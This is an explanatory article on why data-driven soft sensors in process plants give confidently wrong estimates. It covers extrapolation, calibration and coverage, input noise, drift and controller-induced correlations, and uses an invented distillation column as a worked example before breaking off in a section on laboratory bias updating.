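# High-Confidence Errors in Data-Driven Soft Sensors and the Uncertainty-Aware Alternatives

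## What is a soft sensor, and when is it confidently wrong?

A soft sensor, also called a virtual or inferential sensor, is a model that uses readings a plant can take quickly to estimate a quantity it cannot measure quickly. The quantity is usually a quality variable, such as product purity, and the inputs are process variables, which are the temperatures, pressures, flows and levels that ordinary instruments record all day. *Machine learning for industrial sensing and control* (Lawrence, Damarla and colleagues, 2024) names refineries, steel plants, polymer producers and cement works as the dominant users. Some soft sensors are physical models built from mass and energy balances, but most research concerns data-driven ones, which learn the relation between inputs and quality from the plant's own records. Plants had been using soft sensors for about two decades when the field's standard review,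 *Data-driven Soft Sensors in the Process Industry* (Kadlec, Gabrys and Strandt, 2009), was published.

Plants want soft sensors because quality is slow and expensive to measure. According to Lawrence and colleagues, a typical plant samples a quality variable once per eight-hour shift or once a day. *A Soft Sensor Method with Uncertainty-Awareness and Self-Explanation* (Tong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that polypropylene makers test melt flow rate, a measure of how easily the molten plastic flows, in the laboratory only every two to eight hours. A hardware analyser on the line can sometimes measure quality instead, but *The role of artificial intelligence-driven soft sensors in advanced sustainable process industries* (Perera, Ratnaweera and colleagues, 2023) lists its drawbacks as high capital cost, frequent servicing in harsh surroundings, disturbance to the flow of material, and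 delays.

One example of such a delay comes from the debutanizer, a refinery column that strips butane out of gasoline. Operators want as little butane as possible in the stream that leaves the bottom. *Approximated Orthogonal Projection Unit* (2024) describes the plant behind a widely used research dataset, where no instrument measures butane in that stream. The gas chromatograph, which separates a mixture into its components, is on the next column downstream, so its reading arrives long after the liquid has left. *Causal feature selection framework for stable soft sensor modeling* (2026) also uses a debutanizer and gives the same reason for a soft sensor, which is that the delay prevents real-time control.

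### How engineers build one

Lawrence and colleagues describe the usual industrial procedure. A process engineer picks the relevant inputs from knowledge of the plant or, failing that, with a statistical selection method. The team then collects past input readings and laboratory results, deletes samples with outliers or missing values, and matches the two by time. Because inputs arrive far more often than laboratory results, the team discards every input reading without a matching laboratory result. It fits a model to part of the remaining data and tests it on the rest, usually trying a linear model before anything more complex, such as a neural network.

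The test measures how well the model's estimates correlate with laboratory values, and it also measures their root mean squared error (RMSE), roughly the typical size of a miss. A model that passes goes into the distributed control system, the computer network that runs the plant, where engineers compare its estimates with new laboratory results for a while.

This procedure leaves little data. *Application of PLS-Based Regression for Monitoring Bitumen Recovery in a Separation Cell*, by Raghavan, Shah and colleagues, describes a Suncor Energy plant in Alberta that separates bitumen, a heavy oil, from sand. The plant recorded 25 process variables every minute. The laboratory reported two of the three quality variables every two hours and the third every twelve. Thirty days of operation therefore produced 60 values of the third, one for every 720 readings of each process variable.

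Data cleaning can also remove useful data. Some outliers come from broken instruments, but others are real upsets, and a team that deletes both loses the cases in which a good estimate would be most useful. Upsets are hard to model even when they stay in the data. At Suncor, the bitumen content of two waste streams was low except during upsets, when it spiked, and a linear model fitted to the raw values predicted the spikes poorly. A nonlinear transformation of the two variables helped a great deal. Any data-driven model has an operating envelope, the range of conditions over which its builders fitted and checked it, and Perera and colleagues warn that its performance outside that range is difficult to guarantee.

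### What plants do with the estimate

The mildest use of a soft sensor is to advise an operator, who sees the estimate on a screen between laboratory results and decides whether to act. *Towards Intrinsically Calibrated Uncertainty Quantification in Industrial Data-Driven Models via Diffusion Sampler* (Ma, Le Ny and colleagues, 2026) studies an ammonia plant where carbon monoxide left over from one unit poisons the catalyst downstream. The plant measures the carbon monoxide only offline, by gas chromatography, so a running estimate would let operators intervene hours earlier.

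In monitoring, staff or software watch the estimate over time for signs of trouble. The Suncor soft sensors, for example, gave plant staff advance warning that bitumen recovery was falling. A soft sensor can also estimate the same quantity as a hardware instrument, so a growing gap between the two readings suggests that the instrument is failing.

The most demanding use is closed-loop control, in which the estimate drives control actions without a person in between. Perera and colleagues present real-time estimates as a way to bring quality variables into feedback control. Ma and colleagues use an example from a simulated 100,000-litre penicillin fermentation, where a simple linear soft sensor controls the concentration of phenylacetic acid, an ingredient, in thirty of the batches. Lawrence and colleagues place closed-loop control last, after the soft sensor has given consistently reasonable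 results online. Few publications reach that stage. Of the 534 that Lawrence and colleagues counted by method, 414 used industrial data, 107 used simulated data and 13 reported industrial use, though they add that companies may not publish what they run.

An operator who sees an odd estimate can call the laboratory, but a control loop acts on the estimate within its next cycle, so an error leads to a wrong valve position.

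### An invented column

Take an invented distillation column. The impurity in its product, in percent, is

$$y = 0.5 + x^2,$$

where $x$ is the load, meaning the rate of feed, scaled so that 0 is the lowest and 1 the highest load in the plant's records. The customer accepts at most 1.5% impurity. The laboratory analyses one sample every 8 hours. Nobody at the plant knows the formula; the engineers have only the records, which cover $x$ from 0 to 1. At $x = 1$ the impurity is exactly 1.5%, so the column has run up to its limit and never past it.

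The engineers follow normal practice and try a straight line first. If the recorded loads are spread evenly and the measurements contain no noise, the best-fitting line is $\hat{y} = 0.33 + x$. The fit looks good, with a correlation of 0.97 with the laboratory values and an RMSE of 0.07 percentage points.

Then demand rises and the column runs at $x = 1.15$. The soft sensor shows 1.48%, inside the limit. The true impurity is 1.82%, because the model's line stays straight while the actual impurity curves upward. The error of 0.34 points is more than four times the RMSE, and the next laboratory sample may be almost eight hours away.

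### No stated confidence, and false stated confidence

Tong and colleagues observe that soft sensors often give only point predictions, single values with no measure of possible error. An estimate of 1.48% could be off by 0.01 or by 1. Any confidence in it comes from the people who use it, so when Ma and colleagues write that such models often produce "overconfident yet incorrect predictions", the overconfidence is the users' own. They base it on the months in which the estimate followed the laboratory, the two decimal places on the display, or the RMSE in the validation report. In the column, this confidence is justified for loads between 0 and 1 but baseless at 1.15.

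A probabilistic model, which gives a range along with its estimate, can fail in a different way, by stating a confidence that is false. Suppose the engineers add a margin of ±0.14 points to the straight line, wide enough to cover 95% of the recorded cases. At $x = 1.01$, barely past the highest recorded load, the soft sensor now gives an impurity between 1.20% and 1.49%. The whole range is within the customer's limit, but the true value is 1.52%, above the range.

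Neural networks are prone to confident errors. *Calibrated Prediction Intervals for Neural Network Regressors* (2018) describes networks that assign a large share of their probability to a small range of outputs, when the chance that the range contains the true value is considerably lower. *Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression* (Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon, 2018) shows a time-series forecast in which most points fall outside the 90% interval. The forecast comes from a Bayesian neural network, which weighs many possible settings of its parameters.

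The literature tends to call both failures overconfidence, but they need different remedies. A point prediction without an interval needs one, because otherwise there is no stated uncertainty to test. If a model already gives intervals, they need to be checked against many laboratory measurements, because a single miss doesn't show that a 95% interval is wrong. The term high-confidence error covers both cases. It means a large error where the laboratory value falls outside the stated interval, or where a point prediction without an interval gave no reason to suspect a problem.

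### The vocabulary of uncertainty

A probabilistic soft sensor produces a predictive distribution, $p(y \mid x, D)$, which assigns probabilities to the possible values of the quality variable $y$ given the current inputs $x$ and the past data $D$. The mean of this distribution usually serves as the point prediction.

A prediction interval is a range chosen from that distribution to contain the true value with a stated probability. A 95% interval usually leaves out the lowest and highest 2.5% of the probability. If the distribution is normal (a bell curve) with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the interval is $\mu \pm 1.96\sigma$. Bayesian authors, including Ma and colleagues, call this a credible interval.

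Coverage is the share of cases in which the truth falls inside. With $M$ laboratory results,

$$\hat{p} = \frac{\text{number of results inside their intervals}}{M}.$$

Calibration means that coverage matches the stated probability at every level: 50% intervals contain half of the results, 90% intervals contain nine in ten, and so on. Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the mismatch into one number, the average gap between stated probability $p_k$ and actual coverage $\hat{p}_k$ over $B$ levels:

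$$\text{ECE} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{k=1}^{B} |\hat{p}_k - p_k|.$$

If intervals stated at 50%, 80%, 90% and 95% contain 42%, 70%, 81% and 88% of the results, the gaps are 8, 10, 9 and 7 points, and their average gives an ECE of 0.085.

Calibration alone does not make a forecast useful. Kuleshov and colleagues point out that a forecaster can be perfectly calibrated while ignoring its inputs and always predicting the overall distribution of past values. In the invented column, "between 0.50% and 1.45%" is a valid 95% interval for the recorded cases at any load, but no operator could use it. Kuleshov and colleagues therefore also ask for sharpness, meaning intervals as narrow as calibration allows.

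The width of an honest interval has two sources. Noise uncertainty, or aleatoric uncertainty, is the spread from measurement noise and process disturbances, which more data of the same kind does not remove. Model uncertainty, or epistemic uncertainty, is doubt about the model itself, which comes from limited or unrepresentative data. If several models fit the records about equally well, and model $m$ predicts a mean $\mu_m$ with noise variance $\sigma_m^2$, then

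$$\text{total variance} = \text{average of } \sigma_m^2 + \text{variance of } \mu_m.$$

The average of the models' variances is noise, and the variance of their means is model uncertainty. Suppose the column's samples were so few and noisy that a straight line and a curve both fitted them. At $x = 1.2$ the line predicts 1.53% and the curve 1.94%. With a noise standard deviation of 0.05 points and equal weight on the two models, the total standard deviation is 0.21 points, nearly all of it from the difference between the two predictions. Using the line alone would give a standard deviation of only 0.05 points.

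The noise/model split became popular in machine learning from about 2016, and *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that its usual definitions contradict one another. It is wrong to define model uncertainty as whatever more data removes, as is often done. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that some uncertainty is not noise and does not shrink with any amount of data from normal operation, but disappears after a single observation of another kind. For the column, ten thousand more samples at loads below 1 would not show what happens at 1.2 unless somebody already knows the shape of the curve, but one test run at 1.2 would.

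### A correct average over unequal cases

Coverage is an average, so a soft sensor's intervals can meet their overall target and still fail where they matter. Suppose a soft sensor gives 95% intervals for 1,000 laboratory samples. The plant is running normally for 950 of them, and 931 of those intervals (98%) contain the true value. The other 50 samples come from extreme conditions, where only 19 intervals (38%) contain it. Overall coverage is 950 out of 1,000, or exactly 95%, so an engineer who checks only the total would miss the failures in extreme conditions.

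Statisticians distinguish marginal coverage, which holds on average, from conditional coverage, which holds for each input:

$$P\big(Y \in C(X)\big) = 0.95 \quad \text{versus} \quad P\big(Y \in C(X) \mid X = x\big) = 0.95 \ \text{ for every } x,$$

where $C(X)$ is the interval for inputs $X$. Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction*, explain that conformal prediction, a family of methods that sets interval widths from errors on held-out data, guarantees only the marginal kind. Exact conditional coverage is impossible in general without strong assumptions about the data. A plant rarely sees precisely the same conditions twice, so it has no repeated trials from which to learn the error there.

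Average coverage guarantees are weakest for rare conditions. *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that if intervals miss a share $\alpha$ of all cases, coverage in a group that makes up a share $\pi$ of them can fall below the overall rate by at most $\alpha(1-\pi)/\pi$. With 95% intervals, coverage in a group that makes up a fifth of the data can fall short by at most 20 points, to 75%. For a group that makes up a twentieth, like the 50 extreme samples, the bound is 95 points, so every interval in the group could miss while overall coverage stayed at 95%.

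Zhong and colleagues found milder versions of this in real patient data. They forecast markers of Alzheimer's disease in two cohorts and checked the highest-risk subgroup for each of nine attributes. A standard method covered that subgroup less often than stated in 57 of 68 checks, although overall coverage was as promised. The shortfall averaged 6.1 percentage points for subgroups at high clinical risk and zero for demographic ones. Some subgroups had only 40 to 50 patient visits, so the individual figures are rough, but the same pattern would be worrying in a plant because the intervals fell short on the severe cases. Industrial evidence is thinner. *Robust and Reliable AI for Predictive Quality in Semiconductor Materials Manufacturing* (2026) reports that point predictions also get worse near the control limits, and that intervals wide enough to compensate could exceed the control range,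 which would make them useless.

The same thing happens within the invented column's own records. The ±0.14 margin contains 95% of the recorded cases and misses those with the lowest 2.5% and highest 2.5% of loads. At the highest loads, the line underestimates impurity, so the interval misses every recorded case with more than 1.45% impurity, which are the cases closest to the limit.

ECE does not help, because it averages over the same cases. In *Evaluating and Calibrating Uncertainty Prediction in Regression Tasks*, Levi, Gispan and colleagues (2019) construct a model whose stated uncertainty is a random number, unrelated to the inputs or the errors, and prove that it satisfies the definition of calibration proposed by Kuleshov and colleagues. They suggest instead grouping predictions by stated uncertainty and checking whether the actual errors in each group are that large. This would expose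 the random numbers, because the groups with small stated uncertainty would have errors as large as the rest. It might not expose the problem with the column's margin, which is the same width at every load and so puts every prediction in one group. Detecting that problem requires sorting the cases by load.

Such a check needs laboratory samples, and plants have few. One laboratory result every 8 hours makes 90 a month, and if a twentieth of operation is extreme, four or five of those come from extreme conditions. Counting those cases separately would quickly reveal a collapse to 38% coverage. At that coverage, five samples would include two or more misses about 93% of the time, compared with 2% for intervals that really achieve 95%. A drop to 85% would take longer to detect, because distinguishing it from 95% with reasonable reliability takes around 45 extreme samples, or ten months of laboratory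 work.

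## Why do extreme or noisy inputs produce wrong estimates without warning?

A soft sensor's formula returns a number for any readings, even ones the plant has never had before. Unless engineers add a separate check on the inputs, nothing compares today's readings with the recorded data used to build the sensor. How wrong the number is depends on the kind of formula.

### What each type of model does beyond its data

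Most soft sensors in plants are probably linear. Siang, Elnawawi and colleagues (2022), in *Data Quality Over Quantity*, cite a 2010 survey in which linear methods accounted for over 90% of industrial soft sensors in Japan. A linear model extends its straight line forever. In the invented column the best line is, more exactly, $\hat{y} = 0.333 + x$, with an RMSE of 0.075 points over the recorded loads. Its error at load $x$ is

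$$y - \hat{y} = x^2 - x + 0.167,$$

which never exceeds 0.17 points between 0 and 1 but grows roughly with the square of the load after that. At $x = 2$ the line gives 2.33% impurity and the truth is 4.5%. The error of 2.17 points is 29 times the RMSE. The operator would learn that the product is off-specification but would put the impurity at about half its true level, and nothing in the output sets this estimate apart from the good ones.

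The textbook prediction interval for a fitted line hardly helps. For $n$ samples with residual standard deviation $s$ it is

$$\hat{y} \pm t\,s\sqrt{1 + \frac{1}{n} + \frac{(x-\bar{x})^2}{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2}},$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average recorded load and $t$ is about 2 for a 95% interval. The last term widens the interval away from the data. With 90 samples, a month of laboratory work, the interval is ±0.15 points in the middle of the recorded range and ±0.17 at $x = 2$, where the estimate is off by 2.17. The formula allows for doubt about where the line lies, but it takes for granted that the true relation is a line. With 900 samples the interval at $x = 2$ shrinks to ±0.15, so more data of the same kind makes the false confidence slightly worse.

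Neural networks can fit a curve within the range of their training data, but many predict along straight lines outside it. These networks are built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero when their input is negative and pass it on unchanged when it is positive. The network therefore computes a function made of straight pieces joined at kinks, and this function must eventually become straight in any direction from the origin. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proved in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* that when gradient descent trains a very wide two-layer ReLU network, its predictions approach a straight line along any such direction, and the difference in slope shrinks in proportion to one over the distance from the origin. In their experiments, this happened almost immediately outside the training range, where straight lines fitted to the predictions always had an $R^2$ (the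 share of variation that a fit explains) above 0.99. The pattern held for networks of different depths and widths, and the networks failed to extrapolate quadratic, cosine and square-root functions.

The column's impurity is quadratic. Suppose a ReLU network matches it perfectly up to $x = 1$ and then continues at its slope there, 2. At $x = 1.15$ the network gives 1.80%, much closer to the true 1.82% than the line's 1.48%. At $x = 2$ it gives 3.5%, which is one percentage point too low. That error is smaller than the line's, but engineers would be less prepared for it because the network's validation RMSE would be close to zero.

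Xu and colleagues also tested networks with tanh units, which level off at high and low inputs. These extrapolated well only when the true function was also a tanh. Two-layer networks with quadratic units could extrapolate a quadratic function, but four-layer ones failed. A network can therefore extrapolate correctly if its designer builds in the true function's shape, but the column's engineers don't know that shape.

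A regression tree sorts records into groups by thresholds, such as "load above 0.9", and predicts the average of each group. Every load above the last threshold lands in the same group, so the prediction stays the same however high the load goes. A random forest averages many trees, so it behaves the same way. *Progression*, a 2024 paper on extrapolation, compares a random forest with three methods designed to extrapolate better and finds the forest worst in every scenario.

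For the column, a tree with ten equal groups predicts 1.40% at $x = 1$, $1.15$ and $2$. Trees and forests predict averages of recorded values, which cannot exceed the highest value recorded. This plant has never recorded more than 1.5%, so neither model could predict that the product is over the customer's limit.

Kernel models, such as support vector regression, estimate quality from the similarity between the current inputs and the recorded cases. With the usual choice of kernel, the similarity approaches zero as the inputs move away from those cases, and the estimate approaches a constant. *Stochastic Threshold Model Trees* (2020) shows support vector predictions returning to the average of the training data, and finds that neither a linear model, support vector regression nor a random forest extrapolated a nonlinear relation properly. *Quantifying the Quark Gluon Plasma* (2021) shows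 that Gaussian processes with such a kernel also return to a default value, though their stated uncertainty grows as they do so. *High-Tc superconductor candidates proposed by machine learning* (2024) trained models on the lower part of a noisy straight line and tested them on the upper part. Kernel ridge regression and XGBoost, a boosted tree model, never predicted above the highest training value, while a linear model could.

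As the load rose past the recorded range, a kernel soft sensor's estimate would fall back toward 0.83%, the average impurity in the column's records. The sensor would therefore show improving quality while the product got worse.

| Model of the column | Behaviour above $x = 1$ | Estimate at $x = 2$ (true value 4.5%) | Error, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | Same slope forever | 2.33% | 2.17 |
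| ReLU network, perfect fit up to 1 | Last slope forever | 3.50% | 1.00 |
| Tree with ten groups | Flat | 1.40% | 3.10 |
| Kernel model, far from data | Returns to average | 0.83% | 3.67 |

This ranking holds for the column because its impurity keeps rising. If it levelled off above $x = 1$, the tree would do well and the straight line badly. In *Open-Ended Scenario Reasoning for Specialist Model Adaptation*, Zong, Jia and colleagues (2026) trained seven types of model on normal runs of a simulated thickener, a tank that settles the solids out of mining waste, based on a real one in Nanjing. The models estimated the solids concentration of the slurry leaving the bottom, and all seven had an $R^2$ above 0.998 on new normal runs. Under sustained high or low load, the $R^2$ of XGBoost stayed near 1, while that of a Transformer (a type of neural network) fell to 0.87 and that of support vector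 regression fell to −0.04, slightly worse than always predicting the average. XGBoost may have succeeded because the inputs that mattered stayed within their recorded ranges, where trees work best. The results on normal runs did not show which models would fail.

### Ordinary readings in a new combination

An input can be extreme although every reading in it is ordinary. Suppose the column has a temperature $t$, also scaled from 0 to 1, which has always risen and fallen exactly with the load. Three linear models then fit the records equally well:

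$$0.333 + x, \qquad 0.333 + 0.5x + 0.5t, \qquad 0.333 + 5x - 4t.$$

A heater fails, and the plant runs at $x = 0.9$ with $t = 0.3$. Both values are well within the recorded ranges, but the models give impurity estimates of 1.23%, 0.93% and 3.63%. If only load affects impurity, the true value is 1.31%. The records contain no evidence favouring one model over another, so the choice depends on the fitting method and random noise. Partial least squares, a linear method that plants often use, tends to spread small weights over correlated inputs and so avoids the most extreme of the three estimates.

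Xu and colleagues show the same for neural networks that learn linear relations. Given enough data, a ReLU network learns a linear relation correctly everywhere if the training inputs cover every direction. The networks extrapolated much worse when the researchers held one input constant in training or restricted some inputs to one sign. Plants routinely produce such data, for example when a controller holds a pressure steady for a year.

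### How noise gets into the estimate

Every reading contains some measurement noise, and the model multiplies it by its slope. If the load reading has a noise standard deviation of 0.05, the straight line, with slope 1, adds 0.05 points of noise to the impurity estimate. A model that follows the true curve has slope $2x$, so it adds 0.01 points at $x = 0.1$ and 0.10 at $x = 1$. The better model is therefore noisier than the straight line at high loads, where the column is closest to its limit.

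With several inputs and independent noise, a linear model with weights $b_j$ has

$$\sigma_{\hat{y}}^2 = \sum_j b_j^2\,\sigma_j^2.$$

If the load and the temperature both have noise of 0.05, the column model with two weights of 0.5 passes on 0.035 points of noise, less than the single-input model, because the two errors partly cancel. The model with weights 5 and −4 passes on 0.32 points, more than four times the RMSE of the line. Its estimate would jump about even when the column was steady, and an operator could mistake the jumps for real changes in quality.

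Noise in the training inputs does a different kind of damage by flattening the fitted relation. If the recorded loads have true variance $\sigma_x^2$ and noise variance $\sigma_e^2$, least squares finds on average a slope of

$$b_{\text{fitted}} = b\,\frac{\sigma_x^2}{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_e^2}.$$

Statisticians call this attenuation. Loads spread evenly from 0 to 1 have a variance of 0.083. With a poor flow meter whose noise standard deviation is 0.15, the slope drops from 1 to 0.79 and the line becomes $0.44 + 0.79x$. At a true load of 1, this line gives 1.23% on average, compared with 1.33% from the line fitted to clean data and a true value of 1.5%. At a load of 2 it gives 2.01%. More samples don't help, because the noise flattens the line by the same factor in every batch. In ordinary operation with the same poor meter, the flattened line is the best straight-line guess, because a very high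 reading is partly noise and the true load is probably lower. The line fails when the load really is extreme, or when the plant installs a better meter and keeps the old model.

Some input errors are faults rather than noise. If a flow transmitter failed and read zero while the column ran at $x = 0.95$, the line would give an impurity estimate of 0.33% when the true value is 1.40%. Both the false reading and the low estimate are within the recorded range.

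Zong and colleagues tested their thickener models on three milder faults: a constant offset in a pressure reading, a wrongly scaled flow reading and a delayed pressure signal. The average error rose to 28 times its level on normal runs for support vector regression, and to 87 times for a GRU, a recurrent neural network that processes readings in sequence. XGBoost's error rose by less than a tenth. Tree models like XGBoost may tolerate small offsets because their output changes only when a reading crosses a threshold, but the same property limits them at high loads.

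### A predicted variance extrapolates too

Some networks have a second output for their own error variance, so each estimate comes with an interval. The usual training method minimises, over the recorded cases, the average of

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log \sigma^2(x) + \frac{\big(y-\mu(x)\big)^2}{2\sigma^2(x)},$$

where $\mu(x)$ is the estimate and $\sigma^2(x)$ the stated variance. The second term penalises small variances where errors are large, and the first term penalises large variances everywhere. The two balance when the stated variance equals the typical squared error at that input. The method therefore learns how noisy the records are at each recorded load. No case above $x = 1$ enters the sum, so nothing in training pushes the variance up there.

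The network extends what it learned from inputs below 1 to inputs above 1. Xu and colleagues analysed networks with one output and squared error, so their theorem does not directly cover a variance output. But a ReLU network has finitely many linear pieces, so this output must also eventually become linear as the input grows. Designers commonly have the network output $\log\sigma$ or $\log\sigma^2$ to keep the variance positive, and a straight line in the logarithm means that the variance itself grows or decays exponentially.

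Suppose the noise in the column's laboratory results fell steadily with load, from a standard deviation of 0.10 points at $x = 0$ to 0.05 at $x = 1$. A network that continues this trend, halving the value again, outputs 0.025 at $x = 2$. With the earlier ReLU estimate, this gives a 95% interval of 3.45% to 3.55%, while the truth is 4.5%, or 40 predicted standard deviations away. If the noise had instead risen from 0.05 to 0.10, the network would output 0.20 at $x = 2$, and the interval would be 3.11% to 3.89%, which is wider but still excludes the truth. In both cases the width depends on how the noise varied within the records, not on the lack of data at $x = 2$. The variance output therefore estimates noise uncertainty but not model uncertainty.

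### Slow changes

The relation between inputs and quality can change while the inputs still look normal. Cao, Wang and colleagues observe in *Comprehensive Analysis on Machine Learning Approaches for Interpretable and Stable Soft Sensors* that many models assume the data distribution is the same in training and in use, and that this assumption often fails in plants.

*Real-time optimization with online learning for pressure swing adsorption* (Rebello, Fontana and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from a simulated plant. The plant removes carbon dioxide from methane using a solid that holds the carbon dioxide at high pressure and releases it at low pressure. A neural network predicted the methane purity from the feed rate and five cycle settings, with an $R^2$ of 0.997 on test data. When the carbon dioxide in the feed rose from 40% to 50%, the solid could not hold the extra gas, which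 broke through into the product, and purity fell to 76.95%. The network still predicted 92.3% because feed composition was not one of its inputs.

The same network had no input for the age of the solid. After the solid lost half its capacity over 160 cycles, the network predicted 92.67% when the actual value was 83.27%. The actual value fell by only 0.9 points over the first 15% of capacity lost, then by 2.1 over the next 20% and 6.4 over the last 15%, so an early comparison with the plant would have shown almost no error. Catalyst ageing can go unnoticed in a soft sensor in the same way.

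This network's only inputs were the plant's settings, and a soft sensor with live temperatures and pressures might pick up some of the change. But the thickener models of Zong and colleagues had live flow and pressure readings, and they still failed when the researchers changed something that hardly showed in those readings, such as the properties of the slurry or the dosing of flocculant, a chemical that makes particles clump. All seven types of model fell to an $R^2$ between 0.13 and 0.18, and their average errors rose to between 60 and 1,200 times their normal level. A better algorithm would not have helped, because the inputs lacked the necessary information. The same seven types did less badly in a simulated penicillin fermentation, where faults in feeding, cooling, aeration and pH measurement raised average errors to between 2 and 3.5 times their normal level.

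Instruments also drift. If the column's load transmitter drifts down by 0.01 each month, the line underestimates impurity by another 0.01 points each month. That monthly change is about an eighth of the RMSE, too small to notice among normal errors, but after ten months it adds up to 0.10 points. *Assessing Machine Learning Approaches to Address IoT Sensor Drift* (Zheng and Paiva, 2021) tested several published remedies on a public set of gas-sensor readings that drift over time, and performance still dropped substantially.

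Siang and colleagues list further causes, such as pressure taps that plug up from fouling or cold. Laboratory equipment also drifts between calibrations, and when it does, a gap between the estimate and the laboratory value is weak evidence of a model error. *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (2022) lists adversarial activity among the causes of drift, and the model applies the same arithmetic to a manipulated reading as to a true one.

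### Correlations that a controller created

Plant data are recorded while controllers are running, so they reflect the controllers' actions as well as the process. Siang and colleagues retell an example from 1991 about a distillation column whose controller adjusts the reflux, the condensed liquid that returns to the top of the column. More reflux makes the top product purer, but in the plant's data high reflux went with low purity because the controller and the operators added reflux whenever purity dropped. An analyst who didn't know distillation would conclude that reflux harms purity.

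Some invented numbers show how complete the reversal can be. Let $p$ be the change in purity, $r$ the change in reflux and $d$ a disturbance that no instrument measures, such as a heavier feed. The physics is $p = 2r - d$, and the controller responds with $r = 0.4d$, which corrects most of the disturbance. Substituting $d = 2.5r$ gives

$$p = 2r - 2.5r = -0.5r.$$

A soft sensor fitted to these records learns a slope of −0.5 where the true effect is +2. Its estimates are still perfectly accurate as long as the controller behaves as before, because reflux then indicates the size of the hidden disturbance. If an operator switches the loop to manual and raises reflux by one unit with no disturbance present, purity rises by 2 but the soft sensor shows a fall of 0.5. This can happen even when reflux is well inside its usual range.

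Validation on past data cannot find this error, because the validation data come from the same controller. Siang and colleagues advise engineers to check the control system's records for whether each loop was in automatic or manual, and to run planned step tests where the records are too uniform. Rebello and colleagues used simulation to avoid the problem, drawing 11,000 samples that varied the cycle settings independently. A running plant can rarely vary its settings this way.

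### How much deployed soft sensors deteriorate

Some of the clearest measurements come from the Slovnaft refinery in Bratislava. Mojto, Ľubušký and colleagues (2021), in *Data-based Design of Inferential Sensors for Petrochemical Industry*, studied a unit there that treats heavy oil with hydrogen. The refinery had a soft sensor for the purity of the gasoil product, but after changes in feedstock and operating conditions, its estimates had begun to differ significantly from the laboratory results. Nobody at the plant was sure why. The researchers used almost two years of data from 2018 and 2019, including 689 laboratory results. They fitted six linear soft sensors to the earlier half and tested them on the later half without updating them, as if the sensors had gone into service. For comparison, they repeated the test after shuffling the data at random, so that the training and test data covered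 the same periods.

On shuffled data, all six new soft sensors had an RMSE of about 0.086, on a scale where the quality variable runs from 0 to 1. On the later half of the data, their RMSE ranged from 0.103 to 0.190. The refinery's own soft sensor, which uses a single input, was less accurate on shuffled data (0.105), but its RMSE rose only to 0.114 on the later half, where it was more accurate than five of the six new ones. Testing on a random split, as is common in machine learning, would therefore have overestimated the accuracy of all six new soft sensors in the following year.

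The refinery's catalytic cracking unit, which breaks heavy oil into gasoline and lighter products, gave a milder result. It had only 181 laboratory results from 2016 to 2019, and errors on the later half were about the same as on shuffled data. Near the end, however, operating conditions changed and all the new soft sensors drifted away from the laboratory values, while the refinery's existing one, with three inputs, stayed close. The average error over the whole test period did not reveal this drift. Both cases come from one refinery and involve only linear models, so they don't show how fast a neural network would deteriorate.

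Plants usually respond with bias updating, which adds the latest gap between laboratory and estimate to the estimates that follow. Mojto and colleagues consider it a sufficient practical remedy for the drift in the cracking unit. Lawrence and colleagues found that fewer than a third of published soft sensors go further and adjust their parameters as new samples arrive. Bias updating corrects a constant error, such as a steady instrument offset, but not a wrong slope. In the invented column, a laboratory result at $x = 1.15$ would show a gap of 0.34 points, and the plant would add 0.34 to every estimate until the next laboratory result. If the load then returned to 0.5, the soft sensor would show 1.17% for a product with 0.75% impurity, an error of 0.42 points. Without the correction, the error would have been 0.08 points.

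## How does a wrong estimate become a bad control move or a hazard?

When a controller acts on an estimate, it changes the process, which changes the soft sensor's next inputs. An error can therefore move the plant into conditions where the error is larger.

### Once round the loop

Suppose the plant can sell everything the invented column makes. Its engineers connect the straight-line soft sensor to a controller that raises the load until the estimated impurity reaches the customer's limit of 1.5%. At a load of $x = 1$ the true impurity is already 1.5%, but the sensor estimates 1.33%. The controller calculates a margin of 0.17 points and opens the feed valve. If each cycle closes half of the remaining gap, the load rises to 1.083, 1.125 and 1.146, and the true impurity rises to 1.67%, 1.77% and 1.81%. The column settles at $x = 1.167$, where the estimated impurity is 1.5% and the true impurity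 is 1.86%.

Retuning the controller would not help. A loop like this comes to rest only when the estimate equals the target, so at rest

$$y = y_{\text{target}} + (y - \hat{y}),$$

and the whole error ends up in the product. Meanwhile the control room has a flat trend at 1.50% on its screens, which looks like excellent control.

The column's other candidate models would behave differently in the same loop. The ReLU network that matches the column perfectly up to $x = 1$ gives 1.5% there, so the controller stops at the right load and the network's errors further out never matter. The regression tree gives 1.40% for every load above 0.9, so its estimate never reaches the target and the controller keeps opening the valve until the feed pump or some other limit stops it. A kernel model whose estimate peaked at 1.45% would be worse, because past the peak its estimate would fall as the load rose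 and the controller would open the valve faster.

A soft sensor that learns the wrong sign for an input's effect makes the control loop unstable. In the earlier reflux example, the soft sensor learned that one more unit of reflux lowers purity by 0.5, when it really raises purity by 2. Suppose a new controller uses that sensor and correctly responds to low purity by adding reflux, at 0.4 units per point of estimated shortfall. If reflux is slightly too high, the estimated purity is too low, so the controller adds more. The excess grows by 20% every cycle and is more than ten times as large after 13 cycles. If reflux starts slightly too low, the controller keeps cutting it, and the real purity falls while the estimated purity rises.

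A soft sensor that is accurate at steady state can still give a controller wrong estimates while the process is changing. King, in *Practical Process Control Part 22*, describes a distillation column whose soft sensor combines several temperatures. A disturbance at the top affects the upper temperatures quickly and the lower one late, so the estimate first moves the wrong way and then recovers. A disturbance at the bottom produces a different pattern. King recommends leaving out the late input and accepting a less accurate estimate, because its simpler response is easier to control.

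### Correcting the estimate from the laboratory

A laboratory result eventually exposes the error, and the plant responds with bias updating. The usual rule corrects only part of the gap at a time, by changing the bias $b$ in the estimate:

$$b_{\text{new}} = b_{\text{old}} + K\,(y_{\text{lab}} - \hat{y}),$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the corrected estimate at the moment of sampling and $K$ is a correction factor between 0 and 1. King gives 0.35 as a typical value. Plants keep $K$ below 1 because the laboratory makes mistakes too.

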